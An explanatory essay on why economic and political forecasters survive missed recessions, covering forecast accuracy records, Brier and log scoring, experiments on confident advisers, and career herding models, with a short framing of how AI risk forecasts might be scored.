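# Why Forecasters Survive Missed Crises, and How AI Risk Forecasts Could Be Held to Account

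## What it means to miss a break in trend, and how often forecasters do

Economic forecasters estimate how fast output, prices and employment will grow in the coming months or years, and governments, central banks and companies use these estimates to plan. Forecasters have a long public record. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected American forecasts every quarter since 1968. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes country forecasts every April and October, and the firm Consensus Economics collects private forecasts every month. In most years the forecasts are reasonably close to the outcome, but they usually aren't in years when economies shrink. Most forecasters keep their jobs and their readers even after these misses.

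*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) counted 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Private forecasters as a group had predicted 5 of them by April of the year before the recession.

### The record on recessions

An and colleagues compared growth forecasts for 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies with the growth that the IMF later recorded. They counted any calendar year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. They used the average forecast in each Consensus Economics survey for the private sector and the IMF's own forecasts for the official sector. A forecast missed a recession if it still showed growth for that year.

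| Date of forecast | Recessions private forecasters missed (of 153) | Recessions the IMF missed (of 153) | Private false alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Private overestimate of growth in recession years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 | 147 | 8 | 5.85 |
| October, year before | 139 | 136 | 18 | 4.82 |
| April, recession year | 69 | 72 | 27 | 2.01 |
| October, recession year | 35 | 40 | 33 | 0.41 |

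Forecasters usually noticed trouble before a recession but underestimated it. In April of the year before a recession, they expected growth of about 3% on average, much as in any other year. By October they had cut the forecast in 134 of the 153 cases, but they expected output to fall in only 14. They kept cutting their forecasts during the recession year, and caught up with the actual fall in output only as that year ended.

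The private and official columns are nearly identical, and the two groups' errors correlate above 0.9. This counts against any explanation that fits only one group, such as commercial forecasters' need to please clients or the IMF's need to please member governments. Forecasters also missed booms, so optimism alone does not explain the errors. In December of a boom year, their estimates were still about 1.5 points too low. The Unassuming Economist reproduces a *Financial Times* passage in which Prakash Loungani, one of the three economists, says forecasts are "too rooted in thinking that things stay close to normal".

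Andrew Brigden, chief economist at the London consultancy Fathom Consulting, found an even lower success rate in a wider sample. IMF forecasts for 194 countries since 1988 covered 469 recessions, of which the IMF had predicted 4 by the spring of the year before and 13 by the autumn. The four were in Equatorial Guinea (twice), Papua New Guinea and Nauru. The spring forecasts also predicted 24 recessions that did not happen. Brigden's count is inconsistent with the table above, where the IMF predicted 6 recessions in a smaller sample. Different vintages of the data might explain the difference, but on either count the IMF predicted at most 4% of recessions a year ahead.

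Sinclair (2020), in *Continuities and Discontinuities in Economic Forecasting*, concludes that forecasting methods have changed but recession forecasts have not improved. An and colleagues' figures leave a little room for doubt, because all five successes were among the 83 recessions from the Great Recession of 2007–09 onwards and none were among the 70 before it. But some of those later recessions were further years of a slump already under way (Greece alone had six recession years, from 2008 to 2013), and these are easier to predict than the first year.

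### Terms for judging a forecast

A discontinuity is a break in a trend large enough that extending the recent past gives a badly wrong forecast. The size matters because small shifts are common. Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, describes instability as widespread in economic data. Recessions usually qualify as discontinuities because growth is often close to trend the year before, as Brigden notes. The IMF's median spring forecast for a major economy about to enter recession was growth of 2.7%.

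The base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past. For recessions, it was 12% of country-years in the sample above.

A forecast resolves when it can be marked true or false by criteria fixed in advance, and the choice of criteria can decide the result. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates American recessions, weighs many indicators. Newspapers tend to use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP). Rudebusch and Williams (2007), in *Forecasting Recessions*, applied the newspaper rule to the GDP figures available soon after each quarter and found that it missed the recessions of 1980 and 2001. An economist who had predicted "no recession in 2001" would therefore have been right under that rule but wrong according to the NBER.

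A track record is all of a forecaster's resolved forecasts, both hits and misses, because a single hit can be luck. In early 2019, Brigden's firm warned of a global recession that would start in America in 2020 because the American economy was overheating. A recession did start in 2020, but a pandemic caused it, so that hit alone is very weak evidence of skill.

Forecasts are calibrated when events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Scavette (2014), in *Are We in a Recession?*, checked this for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members state the chance that GDP is falling in the current quarter. In the 131 quarters when their average answer was 20% or less, the United States was never in recession. In the 15 quarters when it was between 30% and 50%, a recession was under way in 9. The forecasters' probabilities were too high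 when they saw little risk and too low when they saw more, though 15 quarters is a small sample, and a fall in GDP is not quite the same as a recession.

Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who gives the base rate every quarter will be well calibrated in the long run without distinguishing one quarter from another. Scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to make that distinction. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not, and scores nearer zero are better.

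Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a true belief. The algebra for the Brier score is short. Someone who believes the probability is p and announces q expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the announcement, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get their best expected score by announcing what they believe. If the rule instead used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would get the best expected score by announcing 100%.

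The Brier and log rules penalize near-certain errors differently. Suppose one forecaster gives a crash a 2% chance, another gives it 0.2%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.96 and 0.996, but their log scores are −3.9 and −6.2. A forecast of zero would have a log score of minus infinity.

### Why extending the trend usually looks like skill

In An and colleagues' data, a forecaster who predicted growth for every country in every year from 1992 to 2014 would have been right about the direction of output in 1,153 of 1,306 cases, or 88%. Professional forecasters, predicting in April of the year before, were right in 1,150, so by this crude count they did slightly worse than a fixed rule. Their recession warnings still had some value. Of the 13 recessions they predicted at that date, 5 occurred, or 38%, whereas recessions occurred in 12% of all cases.

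The same is true of probability forecasts. Someone who gives recession a 12% chance every year gets a Brier score of 0.014 in each year of growth and 0.77 in each recession. The average is about 0.11, which looks excellent compared with the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

Siliverstovs (2017), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, compared the errors from extending a trend in expansions and recessions. The simplest method he tested assumes that American growth will equal its historical average. Over 107 quarters from 1985 to 2011, its typical error was about 1.7 percentage points in expansions and 4.5 in recessions. A model that added manufacturing orders, run just after each quarter ended, had errors 6% smaller than a standard statistical benchmark in expansions and 36% smaller in recessions. Most of the improvement therefore came in the 14 recession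 quarters, which is not visible in an average over the whole period. Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, likewise found that simple models were hardest to beat in expansions, while most models did poorly in recessions. Grading forecasters only on the bad quarters would favour whoever predicts disaster every time, a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

*Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002) reports that in industrialised countries, forecasts made the preceding April missed growth by 3.5 percentage points in recession years but by only 0.1 in recovery years. Forecasts for recovery years were probably more accurate because forecasters assumed that recessions end within a year, which is usually true. The same assumption misled them when Britain's recession of 1991–92 lasted longer, and they went on expecting a normal 1992 until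 the middle of that year.

### No chance, a low chance and the wrong date

To say that economists "missed" a crisis can mean several things, and they are not equally damning.

A forecaster can miss a break in trend by all but ruling it out. In late 2007, members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters put the chance of a slump as severe as the one that followed at about 1 in 500, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (excerpted in Investment Performance Guy's *The art of predicting*, 2013). Few people would prepare for an event with odds that low, and the log score heavily penalizes such a forecast when the event happens.

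Giving an event a low chance is different from ruling it out. In December 2007 the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists put the chance of a recession within a year at 38%, according to the same passage. The recession had already begun, so the estimate came too late to count as foresight, but the panel hadn't dismissed the possibility. The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* reported that in February 2008 the forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters saw a 47% chance of a downturn that quarter, alongside a central forecast of 0.7% growth. Another outlet reported the same survey under the headline *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession*. Both reports were accurate, because a forecaster can think growth slightly more likely than contraction and still put the chance of contraction close to 50%.

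An and colleagues counted the 148 misses using central forecasts of growth, so the count shows that forecasters did not think a recession the most likely outcome, but not that they gave it no chance. With a base rate of 12%, a well-calibrated forecaster who had no advance signal would never make recession the central forecast, and would miss every one. A more serious criticism is that signals existed and forecasters neglected them. Rudebusch and Williams provide some support for this. They found that three and four quarters ahead, professionals' recession probabilities held little if any information, and a simple model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates did significantly better. Economists had known about this signal since the late 1980s.

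Forecasters can also recognize a recession late, as the *Wall Street Journal* panel did in 2008. Stekler and Talwar (2011), in *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession*, found that the panel's average probability of a recession stayed below 50% until March, three months into the recession. Between March and May, 40 to 50% of the panel expected GDP to fall in one of the first two quarters. Over the summer far fewer predicted a fall, and the average forecast turned negative only after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September.

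Forecasters can also be early, and an early call is hard to tell from a false one. In late 2022 the Survey of Professional Forecasters put the chance of falling GDP in the first quarter of 2023 at 47.2%, the highest reading since 2009, according to the investment newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes, but GDP grew. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) post reports that in December 2026 the most common answer among macroeconomists was that the next American recession would start in 2029 or later. Anyone who warned of a recession in 2022 without giving a deadline can still say it is coming.

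### Four explanations, and the case of AI

There are four possible reasons why such misses do forecasters so little harm. Audiences may want something other than accuracy from a forecast. Career structures and institutions may protect people who make the same errors as their peers, a possibility the IMF considered in its own inquiry into the 2008 crisis. Forecasters may word their claims so that no event can refute them. Finally, one missed event may be weak evidence about skill, in which case many forecasters who keep their standing after a miss deserve to.

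Economists can test these ideas against repeated recessions, but forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have much less evidence to work with. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. AI risk forecasts are probabilities that AI will cause a stated harm, up to human extinction, by a stated date. The decisive events in both kinds of forecast may happen only once or never. A forecast that gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 will stay open for most of the century unless extinction happens sooner, in which case nobody will be left to score it. If humanity survives to 2100, that single outcome still can't show whether 10% was the right probability.

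## The view that audiences want something other than accuracy

Forecasters who miss a crisis don't lose their customers to those who saw it coming, perhaps because people want more from a forecast than to learn what will happen. Even a wrong forecast can reassure a nervous investor, entertain a television audience, or give readers an authority to cite in an argument. It can also protect a manager who may later have to defend a decision.

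### Other reasons to buy a forecast

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) that audiences want something other than accuracy. Media commentators offer wit and a recognisable point of view, and their readers look clever by quoting them. Academia rewards people for mastering difficult methods. Managers need to maintain support for their projects, which an accurate forecast can threaten. Staff often work hardest when they think a deadline is neither safe nor hopeless, so a manager may prefer that nobody knows the true odds of meeting it. Managers also fear that a record of ignored warnings will get them blamed if a project fails.

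Hanson's evidence is mostly personal experience. He had tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees forecast matters such as sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate, but usually weren't interested. A reporter also told him that a large media firm in the Washington area had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers didn't care. One of these anecdotes is second-hand, and Hanson had a stake in the product the companies turned down. The anecdotes are also about managers and editors, whose interests can differ from those of shareholders and readers.

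In *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong reached a similar view from published studies. He concluded that expertise beyond a low minimum does little to improve forecasts of change, and that regardless of the evidence "suckers will pay for the existence of seers". In one of the studies, Alfred Cowles examined 255 editorials by a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for successful forecasting. The editor predicted 90 changes in the stock market between 1902 and 1929, and 45 of the predictions were right.

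Armstrong suggested that clients who keep paying may be buying protection from blame. New York courts asked psychiatrists to predict which mental patients would be dangerous. Numerous studies had found that psychiatrists could not do this, yet 87% of the courts in one study accepted their diagnosis. At six community hospitals in Michigan, administrators were satisfied with experts' forecasts of how many beds they needed only when these matched their existing beliefs. Otherwise they ignored the experts, and the hospitals ended up with 50% too many beds. The hospital example supports the idea that clients want backing for a decision they have already made. It fits less well with the claim that expertise is worthless, since the experts' lower forecasts would apparently have served most of the hospitals better.

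Armstrong acknowledged that experts had been slightly more accurate in three studies, and that nobody knew how widely the theory applied. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives a purer wartime example of a forecast whose accuracy did not matter to its user. The economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young army statistician, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and advised his superiors to stop using them. They replied that the commanding general knew this, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

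### Tetlock's experts and the media

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest test of political forecasters and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected forecasts from 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided the probability among them.

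*Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives the total as 82,361 forecasts, while Gardner and Tetlock give some 28,000 predictions. Both figures probably describe the same answers, since three probabilities for each of about 27,500 questions answered would make 82,361.

The experts were badly overconfident. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not happen, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Tetlock told the radio show Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. On average they were only slightly more accurate than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and slightly less accurate than a rule that predicted more of the same. They did no better in their own specialty than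 outside it.

As Collins notes, commentators rarely mention that the experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Collins also relays the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock's questions were hard and offered only plausible answers, so random guessing did better than it would have on a mix of easy and hard questions. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with guessing, but it does not explain why the experts lost to simple extrapolation.

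Better forecasters did differ from worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called the two styles hedgehogs and foxes, after a line by the Greek poet Archilochus that Isaiah Berlin made famous: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite theory to many subjects and were more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes combined ideas from many sources and were less sure of themselves. Foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by about 19%.

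The media, however, preferred hedgehogs. Tetlock found that the qualities the media valued most in pundits were inversely related to the signs of good judgment, according to The National Interest's *Outfoxing the Pundits*. On Knowledge at Wharton, he asked listeners to imagine a producer choosing between two guests. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years. The other describes forces pulling both ways and thinks the status quo will probably continue. Tetlock expected the producer to book the first. He said on WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs also tend to have loyal supporters who help them explain away their misses.

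This is good evidence that television does not reward accuracy, but weaker evidence about what viewers want, because producers choose the guests. Jess Todtfeld, a former Fox News producer, told Weinstein (2016, *Political Punditry Isn't Dead, Yet*) that quality mattered little in cable news and that "speed and filling slots" mattered more. Regular appearances could also make experts more confident, rather than confidence leading to more appearances.

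Some clients have a good reason to consult inaccurate forecasters. Tschoegl and Armstrong point out that a client who wants to know the risks needs a range of views as well as a best guess. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, and noticed that fund managers spoke to several forecasters. The two reviewers' rule of thumb for the managers' approach is to consult four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then calculate the average and the spread. Such a client wants hedgehogs to keep their views, because those who move towards the consensus add nothing.

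Tetlock's data partly support this defence. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors tended to cancel out. Fund managers who consult six forecasters can benefit from this averaging, but television viewers who follow one pundit can't.

### Whether confidence wins clients and followers

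Experiments can separate confidence from accuracy, which is hard to do with real pundits. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who had estimated the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. The advisers agreed on whether each stock was more likely to rise or fall, and both were right on 18, but one was 15 percentage points more confident. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the third experiment, the overconfident adviser's confidence also led students to think he had been right more often. Price and Stone called this assumption the confidence heuristic.

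The students may have been trying to reward accuracy but measuring it badly. Suppose one adviser always says 75%, the other always says 90%, and both are right on the same 18 stocks out of 24. The moderate adviser has the better average Brier score, 0.19 against 0.21. But the overconfident adviser is closer to the truth on each of those 18 stocks, and so looks better three times out of four to anyone who compares the two one stock at a time. Only someone who adds up the whole record will see that the overconfident adviser's six large errors outweigh this advantage.

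Competition makes overconfidence worse. In experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), advisers who sold advice to customers were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and this helped them sell. They were more overconfident when they had to compete with other sellers. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* carries a news report of a similar experiment by Don Moore, in which buyers guessed weights and could see how confident each adviser was before choosing one. Confident advisers found more buyers from the start, so advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but the preference for confidence was stronger.

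In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) looked for the same preference outside the laboratory. They chose sport because a prediction about a game can be checked on a known date, whereas someone who recommends a stock can always ask for more time. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected more than a billion Twitter posts and used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They classed a prediction as confident if it used a strong verb, such as "destroy" rather than "beat". They estimated how an account's accuracy and confidence related to its number of followers, adjusting for the account's age and activity.

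| Type of pundit | Extra followers if every prediction were right | Extra followers if every prediction were confident |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 3.5% | about 17% |
| Amateur | 7% | almost 20% |

No producer or editor selects amateurs, so Smith and Wooten concluded that the public itself wants confidence. This is the best available answer to the objection that Tetlock's result reflects the taste of television producers. However, accounts gain followers over years, and popular ones may adopt a bolder style because they are already popular.

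The small reward for accuracy is also weaker evidence of audience indifference than it seems, because the accuracy was mostly luck. Professionals were right 47% of the time and amateurs 45%, according to Science 2.0, so neither group beat a coin toss. The sports network ESPN's account got 41% of its 27 predictions right, and coin tosses would do at least that badly about one time in five. Followers who ignored such a short record missed little information about skill.

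### What happens when people see the errors

Several experiments show that confidence can backfire. In the second of two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), 103 people judged conflicting testimony from a confident witness and an unsure witness to a car accident. They believed the confident witness more at first, but found the unsure one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) explain that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy when they have nothing else to go on, and stop doing so once they can check.

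In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested when people make this switch. They asked 184 participants, mostly students, to estimate people's weight from photographs, with cash prizes for accuracy. Each participant received advice from one fictional adviser. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30% sure. Each adviser was either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all of them, and participants learned the true weight each time. On a five-point credibility scale, participants gave accurate advisers 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if hesitant, and inaccurate advisers 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if hesitant. Being wrong therefore reduced credibility more for confident advisers, but even among hesitant advisers accuracy mattered more than tone.

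In a second experiment with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser had been right. Some learned this for free, some had to pay, and some never found out. The table shows how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the adviser's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

| Information on the adviser's accuracy | Participants | Movement towards confident advisers | Movement towards hesitant advisers | Significant effect of confidence? | Significant effect of accuracy? |
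|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 120 | 0.72 | 0.63 | No | Yes |
| For a fee | 126 | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes | No |
| None | 131 | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes | No |

When the information was free, participants moved 0.82 of the way towards accurate advisers and 0.53 of the way towards inaccurate ones. When they had to pay, only 44% ever bought any. Confident advisers most needed checking, but only 35% of participants with a confident adviser bought information at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

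These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone, whose students did see how the stocks performed. Sah and colleagues suggest that those students paid less attention because they had no money at stake. Price and Stone's two advisers also differed little and were right equally often, so the students could not have shown a preference for accuracy even if they had one.

Other experiments give reason to doubt that people want certainty at all. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", as earlier research had found, but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event more likely than another. When people chose directly between two advisers, most leaned towards the one who included uncertainty, according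 to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. However, they disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) then tested whether people act on uncertain advice when they have money at stake. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made their own predictions, mostly about sports results, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. Half the time the forecast was a single number, such as 45 points in a football game. Otherwise it came with a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people were more inclined to follow the forecast when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Being able to see the adviser's past performance made no difference.

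People seem to accept uncertainty from advisers who sound knowledgeable, and to dislike advisers who don't. This probably varies between people. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seemed certain. Forecasters could also seem more expert by being more confident in some predictions than in others.

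### Indifference or ignorance of the record

The experiments suggest that the general public lacks information about forecasters' accuracy rather than interest in it. People used an adviser's record when they could see it freely, and relied on the adviser's confidence when they could not see the record. Most audiences for real forecasts cannot see one either. As Sah and colleagues note, the predictions of politicians and management consultants are often too vague, conditional or distant to check. Even when people get some evidence, they may interpret it in the adviser's favour. In an experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found that almost two thirds of participants behaved as if they used unclear advice to confirm their existing opinion of the adviser.

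But the public could ask for track records, and it mostly doesn't. Tetlock calls such consumers rationally ignorant because they gain too little from a better forecast to justify the time spent checking. This could explain why so few people in Sah and colleagues' experiment paid for information, which cost one lottery ticket when they could earn at most two per photograph. But the price doesn't explain why people checked confident advisers less often, which suggests that confidence itself discourages the checking that could show it was unwarranted.

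Organisations have less excuse for not checking a forecaster's record. A company planning a factory or a government planning a budget can lose a great deal from a bad forecast, and checking past results would cost little. Yet most spend little or nothing on this, according to Gardner and Tetlock. Hanson's and Armstrong's explanations are more convincing here, because the person who orders the forecast often needs support or protection more than information. Nobody has measured how common this is, and the evidence is still a handful of cases.

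The two explanations lead to different remedies. If audiences rarely see forecasters' records, publishing them in a free and easily read form should change whom audiences trust. Hanson thought people would also have to start thinking less of forecasters with bad records, and he proposed reviving respect for public bets to bring this about. The free-information results are more encouraging, but unlike newspaper readers, those participants earned prizes for accuracy.

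Neither explanation fully accounts for 2008, when the error was public and expensive, and clients could notice it without a published record. In the laboratory, confident advisers lost credibility after being wrong five times in a row. But economic forecasters had missed one recession, and nearly all of them had missed it, so clients who wanted a more accurate forecaster had few to choose from.

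## The view that careers and institutions protect shared errors

A forecaster is unlikely to lose clients to rivals who made the same mistake, and so has a reason to keep forecasts close to theirs. John Maynard Keynes described this incentive among investors who answer to a committee in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He wrote that critics will call an unusual investment rash if it succeeds and show little mercy if it fails, so "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

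### Why it is safer to be wrong together

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modeled the idea mathematically in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. In their model, managers who worry about their reputation in the job market copy other managers and ignore their own information. This is rational for the managers but wasteful for society. The model concerns investment decisions, but the same reasoning applies to published forecasts.

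The argument assumes that some forecasters are skilled and others are not, and that nobody, including the forecasters, knows which are which. Skilled forecasters pick up real information about the economy, so they tend to see the same thing and to make the same mistake when that information is misleading. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, summarises this assumption as "Smart agents observe a piece of the same truth". Unskilled forecasters see only noise, so their errors are unrelated. Agreement between two forecasters is therefore a sign of skill, even when both are wrong.

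To see the size of the effect, suppose that half of all forecasters are skilled and that recession and growth are equally likely. Skilled forecasters all see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and unskilled ones guess at random. Two forecasters publish one after the other, and employers then work out how likely the second is to be skilled.

| Result for the second forecaster | How often it happens if both are honest | Chance that the second forecaster is skilled |
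|---|---|---|
| Right, like the first | 46% | 65% |
| Right alone | 19% | 53% |
| Wrong, like the first | 16% | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 19% | 13% |

If a second forecaster's reputation for skill starts at 50%, making the same error as the first forecaster barely hurts it, but making an error alone ruins it. Two skilled forecasters would have agreed, so when only the second is wrong, the most likely explanation is that the first is skilled and the second isn't.

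Suppose the first forecaster has predicted growth and the second sees signs of recession. The two signals cancel out, so the chance of recession is still 50%. If the second forecaster predicts recession, employers will put the chance that he or she is skilled at either 53% or 13%, an average of 33%. Copying the first forecaster gives an average of about 55% if employers take the copy at face value. Employers who understand the incentive will learn nothing from a copied forecast and stay at 50%, which is still better for the forecaster than 33%. So the second forecaster predicts growth, and the public never hears about the signs of recession.

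Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this result usually doesn't depend on skilled forecasters making the same errors, although Scharfstein and Stein thought it did. If skilled forecasters in the example made independent errors, the second forecaster would be indifferent between the two predictions, but only because recession and growth started out equally likely. If growth had a 60% chance at the start, predicting growth would give an expected reputation of 48% and predicting recession 42%. A forecaster who cares about reputation leans towards whatever already seems likely, and an earlier forecast makes the outcome it predicted seem more likely.

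This matters for recessions because they are uncommon. Forecasters in the example are right 65% of the time on average. Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition, a forecaster benefits from reporting signs of recession only if the chance of recession was at least 35% beforehand. The base rate is about 12%, and a signal that is right 65% of the time would raise the chance to only 20%, so even the first forecaster, with nobody to copy, would predict growth.

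A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would also predict growth after seeing a signal that raised the chance of recession from 12% to 20%, since growth would still be four times as likely. The long list of missed recessions therefore can't show that careers distorted the forecasts. Stated probabilities would be better evidence, because an honest forecaster who saw the signal would move to 20%, while one who was herding would repeat everyone else's number.

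An and colleagues considered whether forecasters missed recessions because they lacked information, and also whether they lacked incentives to predict them, since a wrong call might hurt a forecaster's reputation more than a right one would help it. An and colleagues leaned towards lack of information, partly because forecasters missed booms as well. But the missed booms are weak evidence against herding, because a forecaster who predicts a boom alone also takes a risk.

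### The reward for standing out

Some forecasters have the opposite incentive. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models two groups of forecast users. Regular users check accuracy closely, but occasional users are drawn to whoever did best last time. In the model, the most accurate forecaster therefore gains publicity, which is worth less when several forecasters share it.

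Suppose that 50 forecasters all believe the chance of recession is 12%, and that employers reward only publicity, which is split equally among those whose prediction comes true. If everyone predicted growth, a single forecaster who switched to recession would have a 12% chance of getting all the publicity, instead of an 88% chance of getting a fiftieth of it. Forecasters keep switching until 6 predict recession and 44 predict growth, because each then expects 2% of the publicity and nobody gains by switching. The published forecasts look like a disagreement, although all 50 forecasters believe the same thing. If employers rewarded only accuracy, all 50 would publish the same figure.

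Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 year-ahead forecasts of American growth, which 129 organisations gave to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators between 1976 and 1995. They expected industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, to stay near the average forecast, and independent consultants, who need to attract clients, to stray furthest from it. As predicted, industrial companies differed least from the average, by 0.37 percentage points, and independent consultants most, by 0.82, with banks and securities firms in between. However, the type of employer explained only 10% of the variation, and consultants may simply have had more unusual opinions.

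The press made boldness less risky. *Business Week* ran an article about the economist with the best forecast for the previous year, with a photograph, and Blue Chip honoured its winner at an annual dinner. Reporters had little reason to name the worst forecasters, because they were unpaid and might have stopped taking part. When President Clinton nominated Lawrence Meyer to the board of the Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers noted that Meyer's firm had twice produced the top Blue Chip forecast.

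Such wins were poor evidence of skill. Laster and colleagues compared 38 firms' forecasts with the newsletter's average forecast. Four firms beat the average from 1977 to 1986 and ten from 1987 to 1995, but none did so in both periods. The average's errors were 22% smaller than the typical firm's.

The publicity model explains why somebody has usually predicted whatever happens, but not why the average forecast misses recessions, because bold forecasts on either side should roughly cancel out. Laster and colleagues also mention a cruder strategy that doesn't require being right even occasionally. A forecaster becomes known as a permanent optimist or pessimist so that journalists will call whenever they want that view.

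### Who can afford to be bold

Stock analysts provide better evidence about careers, because they forecast company earnings often and researchers can see when they change jobs. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even after the economists adjusted for accuracy. This is close to what Keynes described, though it applies mainly to newcomers.

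Analysts seem to respond to these career incentives. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer. Experienced analysts may be bolder because their jobs are safer, or because they know more.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that relatively accurate stock analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, optimists did better than pessimists. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer was helping to sell, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. Economists who forecast recessions have far fewer chances than stock analysts to build a record, so accuracy probably protects their careers less.

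Career incentives may not be needed to explain the pattern, though. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual forecasters revise their forecasts too much while the average forecast moves too little. Forecasters who copied one another would probably give too little weight to their own information, so the excessive individual revisions fit overconfidence or a search for publicity better than they fit copying. The same pattern appears among people who don't describe themselves as professional forecasters and presumably have no forecasting career to protect.

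### How forecasters account for a shared miss

The sociologist Olivier Pilmis has studied macroeconomic forecasters through 48 interviews and a database of more than 32,000 forecasts. In *What "Being Wrong" Means in the World of Economic Forecasting* (2015), he found that they usually attribute errors to events that nobody could have anticipated, rather than to a forecaster's mistake. They consider an event more unforeseeable when more forecasters missed it.

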